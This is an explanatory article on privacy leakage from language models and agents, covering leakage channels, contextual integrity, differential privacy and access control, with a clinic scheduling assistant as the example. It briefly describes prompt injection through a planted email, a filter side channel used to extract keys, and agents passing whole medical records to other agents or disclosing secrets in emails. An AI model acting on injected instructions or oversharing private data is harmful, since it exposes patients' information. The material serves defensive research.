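# Privacy leakage from trained models and from agents that retrieve and act

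## What can leak from a trained model and what can leak from an agent

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. During training, software runs the model over an enormous amount of text, some of it about real people, and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to improve its predictions. After training, a company may also connect the model to live private data, such as a mailbox or a patient database, and let it act on what it finds there.

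Model-level leakage is the disclosure of training data through a model's weights or outputs, which can happen even with no data store attached. System-level leakage is the disclosure of data that a running system fetches, passes on, remembers or records, whether or not the model trained on it. The two need different remedies. For example, if a hospital removes every name from its training text, its assistant could still paste a patient's chart into the wrong email.

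For years, most research dealt only with leakage from trained models. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) objected that existing protections largely assumed models "exist in a vacuum", when the models people use are part of larger systems that filter training data, process inputs and check outputs.

### From training text to a working agent

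Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast general collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, specialized set, such as one company's support tickets. At either stage, the weights may encode specific passages, which researchers call memorization. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that fine-tuning carries the higher risk because the sets are much smaller and developers often run through them several times, whereas pre-training typically uses each item once, among a mass of other text. An attacker may exploit memorization to try to determine whether a given record was in the training set (membership inference) or to recover the text itself (extraction). The main formal defense is differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much one unit of data can change what a computation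 releases.

A trained model's weights do not change when it answers a question. Any information it needs beyond its training must be in the context, which is the text it receives for that response. This text includes the developer's instructions, the user's message and sometimes a document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the context before the model answers. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, such as the name of a calendar function with a date and a title, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes that software saves in one session and adds to the context in a later one. Developers usually log each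 step so they can find faults.

Suppose a clinic's scheduling assistant has all of these parts. The clinic fine-tuned the model on several years of old visit notes so that it would understand the staff's abbreviations. The assistant searches current patient records, writes to a calendar run by another company, sends email and keeps a memory, and the clinic logs everything it does. The model runs on a cloud company's computers. This is close to what vendors now offer. According to *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026), Amazon's Connect Health agents can manage incoming patient calls on their own. An Amazon director told a conference that up to 60 percent of such calls concern routine matters like bookings and refills.

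Ruth Hale, one of the clinic's patients, has epilepsy. The fine-tuning set included one of her old visit notes, and her current record lists the diagnosis. She phones to book a follow-up.

### Where one diagnosis goes

A leakage channel is a path through which private data can reach someone not entitled to it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) distinguishes seven in systems where several agents cooperate: final outputs, messages between agents, the arguments of tool calls, the data that tools return, shared memory, logs, and files the system produces. Ruth's booking can involve all seven. The table adds two more, fine-tuned weights and network traffic.

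| Channel | What it might carry about Ruth | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the fine-tuned model | A line from her old visit note | Any user who draws it out with the right prompt; anyone with a copy of the weights |
| Data a tool returns | Her full record, after a search for her name | The model host, since the record enters the context |
| Arguments of a tool call | A calendar entry with the title "epilepsy review" | The calendar company; staff who share the calendar |
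| Message to another agent | "She can't drive because of her seizures, so find a slot near a bus line" | Whoever runs the other agent |
| Final answer or email | A confirmation that mentions the reason for the visit | The person on the phone; anyone who reads the inbox |
| Memory | "Hale, R.: epilepsy, prefers mornings" | A later user whose session calls up the entry |
| Logs and visible reasoning | Every step above | Engineers, a log-analysis vendor, an intruder |
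| Files the system produces | A weekly appointment sheet with a "reason" column | Anyone with access to the folder |
| Network traffic | No readable words, but the size and timing of messages | Someone who watches the connection |

A check on the assistant's answers covers only one of the nine rows, so it can miss leaks in messages between agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues audited healthcare workflows in which a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, yet it sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent.

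The form of the data also affects how easily a leak can be detected. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) uses the same seven channels and sorts them by how a private value appears in each. Tool arguments and memory entries are structured, with the value in its own field. Answers, messages between agents and logs are free text, where a model often paraphrases the value. A program that searches for the word "epilepsy" would find Ruth's calendar entry but miss the message about her seizures.

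The diagnosis can appear inside the system without being leaked. The assistant cannot book a neurology follow-up without some idea of what the visit is for. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent as a system that selects items from a sensitive source, assembles them into a context, runs the model, and exposes something to an observer. The paper calls the set of items the system selected, U, internal exposure, and the set an attacker can recover from what is visible, V, external leakage. If the assistant fetches Ruth's name, phone number, medication and diagnosis but shows only her name in its confirmation, U contains all four items and V contains only her name.

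El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak at an earlier stage. Each of their test scenarios has a vault of private fields and a shorter list of the fields the task requires. A leak occurs when content in any channel matches a vault field outside that list more closely than a set threshold. Suppose the scheduling assistant sends Ruth's whole record to a second agent that the clinic also runs, and no outsider reads the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues would count a leak, because systems store such messages and an intruder or an infrastructure provider may read them later. Huang and colleagues would count only an exposure. Both definitions are defensible, but a leakage rate measured under one is not comparable with a rate measured under the other.

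### Who might be looking

Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, sort adversaries by intent, position, and what they can observe. They think it matters most whether the adversary sees only the final answer or also the queries, retrieved results, tool arguments and memory entries behind it.

An outside attacker, who has no account at the clinic, can phone and pretend to be Ruth, or can plant text where the assistant will read it, such as in an email to the clinic's inbox. The second method is called prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. If the injection works, the assistant can leak the diagnosis through any channel it can write to.

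An over-curious user has legitimate access but asks for more than their job requires, such as a receptionist who looks up a neighbor. This person normally sees only the model's answers but can ask more than one question. The traditional protection is access control, which means rules enforced outside the model on who may read which data.

The tool provider, here the calendar company, receives whatever the assistant writes into a booking. It can learn about Ruth's epilepsy from an appointment title even if it keeps to its contract. Information-flow control, which labels data and uses the labels to block forbidden flows, is meant to stop the assistant from sending that title.

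The model host receives more than any of them. Every time the model responds, the whole context passes through the host's machines, including the parts of Ruth's record that never appear in an answer. A filter on outgoing email doesn't prevent the host from receiving this data.

Private information often leaks without an adversary. In *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah (2025) recalls a live OpenAI demonstration in which ChatGPT had to organize a Secret Santa, a gift exchange where nobody is supposed to know who is buying for whom. The model received the names and gifts, then wrote an email that disclosed everyone's gift to everyone and reminded them to keep the gifts a surprise. None of the disclosed information had to come from the model's training.

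### Two tests for telling the leaks apart

Suppose Ruth's employer phones the clinic and the assistant mentions her epilepsy. The diagnosis could have come from the old visit note, through the model's weights, or from the current record, and the answer would sound the same either way. Two thought experiments separate the cases. If the assistant would still reveal the diagnosis with every data store disconnected, the leak is model-level. The leak is system-level if the diagnosis would still come out with the stores reconnected and the model replaced by one that never trained on the clinic's notes.

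A leak can survive both tests. Ruth's diagnosis is in both the weights and the database, so the clinic has two leaks to fix. A leak can also survive neither test. Suppose the database lists patients only by number, and the model has memorized from an old note that patient 4471 is Ruth Hale. Disclosing her diagnosis then takes both the database, which holds the diagnosis, and the fine-tuned model, which links it to her name, so removing either one stops the leak.

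The first test works only if "data store" covers everything the system keeps outside the weights, including the list of training text that an output filter checks against. Some products use such a filter, intended to protect privacy, to block any answer that repeats training text word for word. An attacker who can get the model to produce a candidate passage learns from the block that the passage was in the training set, and one who knows how a secret string begins can try out continuations. Debenedetti and colleagues used this method to extract private cryptographic keys from a public model's training set, and it works even for keys that the model had not memorized. Although the leaked text is training data, the leak is system-level by both tests, because removing the filter's list stops it and replacing the model does not.

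Data stored in a system's logs can also end up in a model's weights. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, point out that a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in a commercial chatbot may release the whole conversation for training, even after opting out (provider terms differ and change). The clinic could also cause this by fine-tuning next year's model on this year's logs. Ruth's phone call, at first a system-level risk as a log entry, would then end up in the weights, where deleting the log no longer removes it.

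Not all authors divide the field this way. Du and colleagues discuss attacks on document stores under training-data risks because they treat examples placed in a prompt as a third stage of learning, after pre-training and fine-tuning. But no weights change at that stage, and a different model given the same prompt could disclose the same text, so these are system-level leaks by the second test.

The second test is hard for an outsider to carry out, because few people can retrain a commercial model without one clinic's notes. A researcher can instead plant data. If they invent a patient after the model was trained, put the record in the database and later find it in an email, the record cannot have come from the weights.

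### When a flow of information is a leak

All of this assumes that someone can say who is entitled to what information, and a list of sensitive words can't determine that. Ruth's diagnosis is sensitive, but it should reach the neurologist who will treat her. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, built a theory on this kind of case. Contextual integrity is the view that privacy is the flow of information that is appropriate under the norms of a particular social setting, such as healthcare or banking.

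Describing an information flow requires naming the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) calls these terms the transmission principle. For example, a credit bureau may send a report to a bank if the mortgage applicant has signed a waiver. Sending the same report without the waiver would be a different flow. Changing a single element can make an acceptable flow look wrong. Most people would accept Ruth's clinic sending her diagnosis to the neurologist, in confidence, for treatment. Sending the same diagnosis to the calendar company looks wrong, and so does sending it to the neurologist on terms that allow resale.

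A flow of information that breaks an existing norm can still be acceptable, since new technology often breaks norms and people welcome some of the results. Nissenbaum therefore also compares the new flow with the old by their effects on the people concerned, on general values such as fairness, and on the purposes of the setting. For example, loose rules on access to medical records harm patients and others if they lead patients to avoid diagnosis.

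AI research rarely keeps this second step. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models and judged that eight depart from its basic definition of privacy. Those works treat privacy as secrecy, as sharing the minimum of data, or as compliance with the law. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu note that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. In the later *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi and colleagues likewise cite contextual integrity but test for strict data minimization. This substitution is practical because a program can check thousands of agent runs against a list of necessary fields, while no comparable program exists for the norms of a clinic. But the resulting score measures only how often an agent shared something the task did not need, which is a narrower question than whether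 Ruth or her doctor would object.

### Where researchers have looked

Mireshghallah and Li argue that research on AI privacy has focused too narrowly on memorization when other risks are more pressing. They divide privacy incidents into five types and classify a decade of papers by type.

| Type of incident | What it would be in Ruth's case | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage via regurgitation | The model repeats a line of her old visit note | 48.4% |
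| Direct chat leakage via uninformed consent or compromised provider | A breach at the model host exposes transcripts of her calls | 43.6% |
| Indirect chat and context leakage via input-output flow | The assistant puts her diagnosis in an email to someone else | 2.0% |
| Indirect attribute inference | Someone has a model guess her epilepsy from posts about giving up driving | 5.8% |
| Direct attribute aggregation | Someone has a research agent gather scattered public mentions of her illness | 0.2% |

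Regurgitation is model-level leakage, while chat leakage and context leakage are system-level. The last two types are neither, because they involve the model working out or collecting facts from material that was already available.

The count covers 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and security between 2016 and 2025. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers, and Mireshghallah and Li checked samples by hand. The first two types together account for 92 percent. Work on the second type mostly uses cryptography and related methods to keep raw data away from a central server, such as computing on encrypted text or training on users' own devices. The other three types make up 4.4 percent of the papers at machine learning conferences, 13.4 percent at security conferences and 20 percent at language-processing conferences.

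The large figure is reliable enough, but the small ones are uncertain. In the final check of the sorting, the model classified 96 percent of 50 papers correctly. At the same error rate, it would misplace about 53 papers across the whole collection, and the entire context-leakage category, which includes agents, has only about 26. A ten-year total was also bound to show few papers on agents built around large language models, because nobody was publishing on them in 2016. Lahjouji and Colaco note that much of the recent work exists only as preprints, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

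More fundamentally, a count of papers measures attention, not harm. Showing that researchers are looking in the wrong place would require knowing how many people each type of incident has hurt, and how badly. Mireshghallah and Li offer individual cases instead. Several of the largest are breaches of the second type, which 43.6 percent of the papers already address. In one, a publicly accessible database at the Chinese company DeepSeek held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. Mireshghallah and Li reply that the research on this type does little about misleading consent or court orders. They consider the risk of memorized text leaking word for word from pre-training overrated, but they call the risk from fine-tuning real and understudied. That second risk applies to Ruth's old visit note, which was in the fine-tuning set.

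## What differential privacy proves, in training and at retrieval

Even if the clinic deleted every name from its old visit notes before fine-tuning, the unusual seizure history in Ruth Hale's note might still identify her. Differential privacy (DP) limits the influence of every record regardless of its content, so it doesn't depend on someone spotting what is sensitive.

In the simplest case, the clinic publishes a count of its patients with epilepsy, and a reader already knows the diagnosis of every patient except Ruth. If the reader knows of 40 cases and the clinic publishes 41, the reader learns that Ruth has epilepsy. If the clinic first adds random noise that typically shifts the number by one or two, the reader can't be sure whether the true count was 40 or 41. The noise can be small because one patient changes the count by at most one.

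The general definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one unit of data, such as one visit note. A randomized computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The definition requires any outcome to be almost as likely without Ruth's note in the data as with it. "Almost" means within a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The factor is 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. The allowance has to be tiny, because a program that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* that practitioners usually set δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of individuals.

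### Private training, step by step

Training is also a computation, and its output is the model's weights. The standard way to make it private is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives short pseudocode for it. Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, from the start of pre-training. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the settings.

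At each training step, software draws a random batch of examples. In VaultGemma, an example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a batch has about 518,000 examples. For each example, the software computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to adjust the weights to predict that example better. If the gradient's length as a vector exceeds a limit C, the software scales it down to length C, which is called clipping. Clipping limits how much any one example can change the weights in a step, including a note with a rare diagnosis and odd phrasing that would otherwise change them a lot.

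The software adds up the clipped gradients, adds bell-curve noise to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size:

update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / batch size

VaultGemma's noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61 × C in each number. Since no sequence can contribute more than C in total, an observer who saw the noisy sum could not be sure whether it included a particular sequence.

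The last part is adding up the privacy loss across training steps. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps, and each one reveals a little more about the data. A program called a privacy accountant computes the total ε from the noise level, the number of steps and the chance that a sequence enters a batch. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch, and an observer doesn't know which batches included it. Without this uncertainty, the same noise would give a much larger ε.

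The amount of noise added during private training doesn't depend on batch size, so developers use huge batches to reduce its effect. This takes computing power they could have spent on a larger model. McKenna and colleagues trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and found that, for a given amount of computing power, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. More computing power sometimes barely helped unless the dataset or ε also grew. Sinha and colleagues adapted these scaling laws for VaultGemma and predicted its final training loss to within 1 percent.

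### What the guarantee means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker has VaultGemma's weights and one sequence of text, and wants to know whether the sequence was in the training set. Let D be a training set that includes it and D′ the same set without it. Let S be all the finished models that would lead the attacker to answer yes. If Google trained on D, a yes is a true positive, and if it trained on D′, a yes is a false positive. Putting these into the definition gives

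true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

VaultGemma guarantees ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. An attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1 percent can therefore detect at most about 7.4 percent of the sequences that were in the training set. This holds for any attack, even if the attacker knows all the other training data and has unlimited computing power.

An ε of 2 is still far from perfect secrecy. The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, which gives a second limit. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) combines the two limits. For ε = 2, they allow an attacker who tolerates a 12 percent false positive rate to find as many as 88 percent of the true members. The guarantee can't rule out such an attack, but it doesn't show that one exists.

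The protection is much stronger for text that is hard to guess. Suppose one sequence contains a random 16-digit account number. If the model is trained without that sequence, an attacker has a one in 10¹⁶ chance of guessing the number on a single try. If the sequence is included, the chance is at most e² × 10⁻¹⁶ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. Almost all of this bound comes from δ. VaultGemma's δ is roughly one divided by the number of sequences. That is larger than the convention Zheng and colleagues describe, though McKenna and colleagues call a δ of that order common.

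### Documents that fill more than one sequence

All of these figures are for one sequence, and the guarantee treats each copy of a document as a separate unit. VaultGemma's training data often contains the same document more than once. Sinha and colleagues sampled the data from many sources, giving better ones higher weights. A document could appear up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three.

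To find what remains for the whole document, take away one copy at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^ε, so m removals can change it by e^(mε). The δ terms grow as well, because each later factor multiplies the earlier allowances. This is group privacy, and it gives a guarantee of mε and δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((m−1)ε)). Applied to VaultGemma, it gives these limits:

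| Sequences affected | ε | δ | Most true positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 54.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.8% |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | over 99.9999% |
| 14 | 28 | above 1 | no limit |

For a document with seven copies, the membership guarantee offers almost no protection. Unguessable text still has a little, because the chance of naming the 16-digit number is at most about 1 in 48,000. But the training software also splits long documents across sequences. A document that fills two sequences and appears seven times affects 14 sequences, which pushes δ above 1. Every program satisfies the definition when δ is above 1, so the definition guarantees nothing about that document.

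Group privacy gives a worst case, and the real model may reveal far less. Extraction experiments on the trained model can test how much it reveals, and Sinha and colleagues found no memorized text in theirs. Still, the mathematical guarantee applies to each sequence of text rather than to each person, so someone whose illness comes up in 20 sequences has a guarantee of ε = 40.

Developers can choose the person as the privacy unit instead. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes fine-tuning methods that clip the combined gradient of each user's records, which avoids the rapid growth of δ. The clinic would have to group all of Ruth's notes before clipping, which requires a reliable list of them, including any note in a relative's chart that mentions her.

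The proof also depends on how the software works. The accountant's formula assumes a particular way of drawing batches, but Lin and colleagues note that one study of user-level fine-tuning shuffled its data instead. Sinha and colleagues wrote a data loader for VaultGemma that closely follows the assumed sampling. They also reused a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that Google had built without DP, so the guarantee doesn't cover what the tokenizer reveals about the text used to build it. DP limits what the finished model reveals to others, but it doesn't hide the raw data from the trainer or from a thief who copies the clinic's training folder.

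Even when the proof is correct, differential privacy also allows inferences that many people would dislike. If the clinic's model learns that patients on a certain drug usually have epilepsy, someone who knows that Ruth takes the drug can guess her diagnosis. The guess doesn't depend on her note, because the model would have learned the same pattern from other patients.

### Combining and reusing private results

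Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a new model every year and Ruth's note is in the training set for three of them, each trained with ε = 2. Someone who obtains all three models can combine information from them. The composition theorem limits the total privacy loss by adding the ε values and adding the δ values, so the total ε here is 6. Researchers call ε a privacy budget because it adds up this way. The theorem holds even if the clinic designs each year's training after looking at the previous model.

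The other basic rule, post-processing, is that any further computation on a private result keeps the same guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the raw data again. The clinic can compress the model, publish it or query it a million times without using any more of the privacy budget.

Zheng and colleagues use both rules in a method for private fine-tuning. Ordinary DP-SGD adds noise in as many dimensions as the model has weights, and in a large model most of that noise lands in directions that fine-tuning hardly uses. Their method uses part of the privacy budget for a short private training run, then uses how the weights moved to choose a small set of directions that matter. Choosing them uses no more of the budget, because the calculation relies only on weights that are already private. The rest of the budget goes to a second run that adds noise only in those directions, and the two parts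 add up to the promised ε.

This would cover the visit notes in the clinic's fine-tuning set, but not the text another company used to pre-train the model. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling a model "private" can give a false sense of security when only the fine-tuning was private, because the base model may already have memorized personal data from the web.

### Why a privately trained model can still repeat its context

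Now suppose the clinic has trained its model with a very small ε for each patient. When the assistant looks up Ruth's current record, software puts the record in the model's context, and the model can still copy her diagnosis into an email.

For a fixed context, the guarantee limits how much the answer could change if Ruth's old note had been missing from training. It doesn't limit how much the answer changes with the context. For example, a program that copies its context word for word has no training data, so it satisfies differential privacy for training with ε = 0, but it leaks everything it receives.

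The post-processing property of DP doesn't cover retrieval, because the search goes back to raw data, even if Ruth's old note is in both the training set and the database. The weights would reveal little about the note, but the search result would contain all of it. To protect retrieved records with DP, the clinic has to add noise between the records and the answer.

### Voting over retrieved passages

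Suppose a patient asks how long drowsiness usually lasts after starting an epilepsy drug, and the clinic wants to answer from its own records. *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this by having copies of a model vote on the answer. If the search finds 40 notes, the software could split them at random into ten groups of four and give each group to a separate copy. Each copy proposes the next token of the answer, and the software adds noise to the vote before picking a winner.

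Ruth's note is in one group, so it can change only one of the ten votes. Dealing the notes at random matters for the proof because, if the software grouped them by relevance, replacing one note could move many others up or down the ranking and change several groups at once.

Every token uses part of the privacy budget. Koga and colleagues asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, and their first version used up its budget after "The Great Gatsby is a", one word before the answer. But a model doesn't need private documents to write "Gatsby", which was in the question. Their second version also runs a copy of the model without documents, and a noisy test checks whether enough voters agree with that copy's next token. The software uses that token if they do and takes a private vote only if they don't. The total budget used, including by the tests, then depends on how many tokens need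 the documents and hardly on the length of the answer.

With this change, the system at an ε of about 10 outperformed a model without documents. The proof assumes that each document comes from a different person and that the model never trained on the document store. The clinic's assistant may break both conditions, because Ruth can have many notes in the store and the model's fine-tuning set included old notes.

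A reported ε can also cover less than the whole answer. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a method that adds extra noise to risky tokens as the model writes. One version of its accounting includes only those tokens and leaves tokens classed as low-risk unprotected, so its total does not bound what the complete answer reveals about the retrieved passages. In the voting method, by contrast, the tokens that use little of the privacy budget come from a copy of the model that received no private passages.

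### From one answer to a whole session

Lahjouji and Colaco observe that the classical tools of data privacy were designed for stored data and one-time releases, whereas an agent interacts with live data over many steps. For DP, the first consequence is that privacy losses add up. If each answer has an ε of 10, a hundred answers have a total ε of 1,000. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that repeating the voting method could require a budget that large to give useful answers. Better composition theorems exist, but Zhang calculates that at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴ per answer, even the best general theorem lowers the total of 1,000 by less than 0.0001.

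Wu and colleagues instead give each document its own budget. A question draws on a document's budget only if the document is relevant enough to pass a threshold, and the software stops using a document when its budget is gone. Ruth's note then has the same total guarantee no matter how many questions other people ask about other matters. With a total ε of about 10, this system answered sets of 100 general-knowledge questions, 400 linked questions and 100 medical questions.

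The drawback is that popular documents run out first. In the main experiments, each document could serve only one question. Zhang calculates that if questions arrive at random, a document relevant to 1 percent of them has an even chance of lasting about 70 questions, and one relevant to a quarter of them, fewer than three. In a clinic, where staff repeatedly ask about the same patients and drugs, the assistant would soon lose its best sources.

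The clinic could instead use its privacy budget once, on a differentially private method that generates artificial records resembling the real ones, and let the assistant search only those. Because of the post-processing property, the assistant could then answer any number of questions without further privacy loss. But its answers could not draw on any detail that the artificial records miss.

All of these systems guarantee privacy per document, and extending the guarantee to a whole person weakens it as severely as it did for VaultGemma. For a patient with 20 records, an ε of 10 per document becomes 200. With the δ of 10⁻⁴ that Koga and colleagues use, two records are enough to raise δ to about 2.2, and a δ of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

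Zhang, who also worked on both of these retrieval systems, found no argument in the papers that ε = 10 suits a real deployment. The methods start to be useful at about that value. At ε = 10, the definition allows an attack that separates members from non-members almost perfectly. Attacks on these systems have been much less accurate, but those results apply only to the attacks and documents tested, and the guarantee would also have allowed the attacks to succeed.

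### Facts that depend on each other

An agent can also reveal the same fact in several forms. Suppose Ruth's assistant sends her weight to one service and her body mass index to another, with separate noise added to each. If the services share their data and know her height, they have two noisy readings of her weight, which they can combine into a better estimate than either gives alone.

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) shows how much worse this can get. It uses metric DP, where the allowed factor is e^(ε × d) and d is the distance between two possible values, so similar values are harder to tell apart than very different ones. Suppose the agent releases a number x between 1 and 100, and separately releases 1/x. Near x = 1, a small change in x makes a large change in 1/x. If the noise added to 1/x is suited to its overall range,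 the second release can therefore reveal x up to about 100 times more sharply than the stated ε suggests.

RootGuard adds noise to each basic value once and saves the result. If a service requests the value again, the agent returns the same noisy number, and it calculates any derived values from the saved numbers. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, neither kind of request reveals anything more. In simulations with US health survey data, an attacker who requested the same value 16 times cut the error of their estimate from 21.8 to 6.2 percent when each reply had fresh noise, but gained nothing from repeated requests against RootGuard. For the same total privacy budget, RootGuard also gave more accurate medical scores, with an average error of 7.8 percent against 20.3 percent in one comparison at ε = 0.1.

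The paper's formal bound on the attacker's advantage is too loose to be informative, because an advantage can't exceed 1 and the bound is a sum of terms that are each at least 1. The post-processing argument doesn't depend on this bound. A more practical concern is the assumption that the agent recognizes every sensitive value in the conversation. The noise also suits lab results better than diagnoses, because a blood sugar of 95 can be changed to 98 and remain usable, while a diagnosis such as epilepsy can't be changed slightly.

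### What an agent remembers

Personal facts often leak through an agent's advice. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a meal-planning app that can't ask whether a user has diabetes but keeps receiving suggestions suited to someone who watches their blood sugar. Taken together, the replies reveal the diagnosis even though none of them states it.

In their design, the model that writes the replies never receives the user's memories. A separate, trusted program reads them and chooses from a fixed public list of instructions, such as "give advice that takes blood sugar into account" or a generic alternative. The choice is random, with higher odds for more useful instructions:

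probability of an instruction ∝ e^(ε × usefulness / 2Δ)

Here Δ is the most that the usefulness scores can change when the protected memories change. The program keeps a separate privacy budget for each protected attribute, such as diabetes or debt, and deducts from the budget of every attribute that the memories it reads could reveal. If the app asks for a cheap dinner, and the entries on food bear on both diabetes and debt, the program must have enough left in both budgets. Otherwise it returns the generic instruction. Each budget then limits leakage over the whole conversation, however the app chooses its questions.

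The proof depends on someone listing every memory that could reveal an attribute. For Ruth's epilepsy, the list would have to include her neurologist's name, her evening medication and the fact that she doesn't drive. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to any entry missing from the list. The proof also requires the program to decide which entries to read without looking at their contents. Most memory searches work by content, so they would need their own privacy mechanism and budget.

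### When an action uses raw memory

Lin and colleagues ask whether such guarantees can be added together when a private fact affects several parts of an agent. In their example, the fact is that evening appointments don't suit the user. The agent rewrites its own instructions based on past bookings, and it also reads the fact from memory when it makes a new booking.

Each part has a known cost. Suppose the agent makes K private calls to draft new instructions, each with budget (ε₀, δ₀), then spends ε_v to choose the best draft and at most B on reading memory. Someone who sees the chosen instructions, the conversation and the booking has a total guarantee of

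(Kε₀ + ε_v + B, Kδ₀)

For instance, ten calls at ε = 0.1 each, a choice at 0.5 and a memory limit of 2 give a total ε of 3.5. The bound also covers the booking if the agent decides on it using only those private results and public information.

The guarantee fails as soon as the booking step uses the original memory. Suppose the calendar offers two daytime slots and one in the evening. An agent that respects a user's restriction against evening appointments never books the evening slot, so the probability of an evening booking is 0. Differential privacy then limits that probability for an otherwise identical user without the restriction to e^ε × 0 + δ, which is δ. If the agent always gives the second user the evening slot, δ must be at least 1, which guarantees nothing. The only way to keep the guarantee and never book a restricted user in the evening is to stop offering evening appointments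 almost entirely, even to people who want them.

This argument is theoretical, and Lin and colleagues did not run the complete agent. But it applies to any action that must always respect a private fact, and it applies across sessions. If the user later asks the agent to forget the restriction and a linked service receives a deletion notice, the notice reveals that there was something to delete. Deleting the memory also doesn't hide bookings the service has already seen.

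### Why DP can't return one patient's appointment

The same reasoning limits any system that shows people their own records. Zhang applies it to an assistant that displays its sources. If Ruth's record is not in the database, the assistant can't display it, so the probability of displaying it is 0. If her record is present, DP requires that probability to be at most δ, however large ε is. Choosing at random which real records to display doesn't change this limit.

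Ruth's appointment time is a slightly different case, because the assistant could give some time whatever her record contained. Suppose there are 20 possible slots and the assistant treats them all alike. To satisfy DP with δ = 0, it can't give the right slot more than e^ε times as often as each wrong one, so it is right at most e^ε / (e^ε + 19) of the time. With ε = 2, that is 28 percent. With ε = 10, it can be right 99.9 percent of the time, but it would then be right just as often for a stranger who asked the same question.

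The definition of differential privacy is the same whether the answer goes to Ruth or to her employer. It suits questions about many patients, such as how common a side effect is, where no one needs to learn about any particular person. But when Ruth calls about her own appointment, the clinic has to check that the caller is Ruth and then give her the exact time.

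## What access control and information-flow control prove about a running agent

The clinic's assistant needs rules that depend on who is asking, so that it can give Ruth Hale her exact appointment time and tell a stranger nothing. Access control determines which records the assistant may read on someone's behalf, and information-flow control determines where it may send what it has read. Neither adds noise, so an authorized person can get a complete and exact answer.

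### Who may read what

Lahjouji and Colaco describe three kinds of access rule. Role-based rules attach permissions to jobs, so every receptionist may open the appointment book and every neurologist may open charts. Attribute-based rules add conditions on the person and the record. With these, the clinic could let neurologists open only their own patients' charts. Purpose-based rules compare the reason for a request with the reason the clinic collected the data. A neurologist could open Ruth's chart to treat her but not to recruit her for a drug trial. All three can apply to single rows and columns, so the assistant could read Ruth's phone number without seeing her diagnosis.

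Models are unreliable at enforcing access rules, so ordinary software has to do it. Lahjouji and Colaco cite benchmarks in which even strong models handled conflicting permissions poorly. They also describe a safer design: a model writes a database query, and separate software checks it against the access policy before running it. The purpose of a request is the hardest thing to check, because if the assistant states its own purpose, an injected instruction could make it state a false one.

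Document search software should exclude the documents a user may not read before it ranks the rest. Suppose a receptionist at a clinic searches for "seizure". If the software ranks every document in the clinic, keeps the best ten and then removes seven that the receptionist may not read, getting three results instead of the usual ten reveals that others exist. If it excludes the forbidden documents first, they don't affect the results.

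Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, state this property formally. Let D be the whole document store, U the people who will receive the answer, and D_U the documents that everyone in U may read. A system f that answers a question x satisfies noninterference if, for any two stores D and D′ with D_U = D′_U and every set S of possible answers,

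Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

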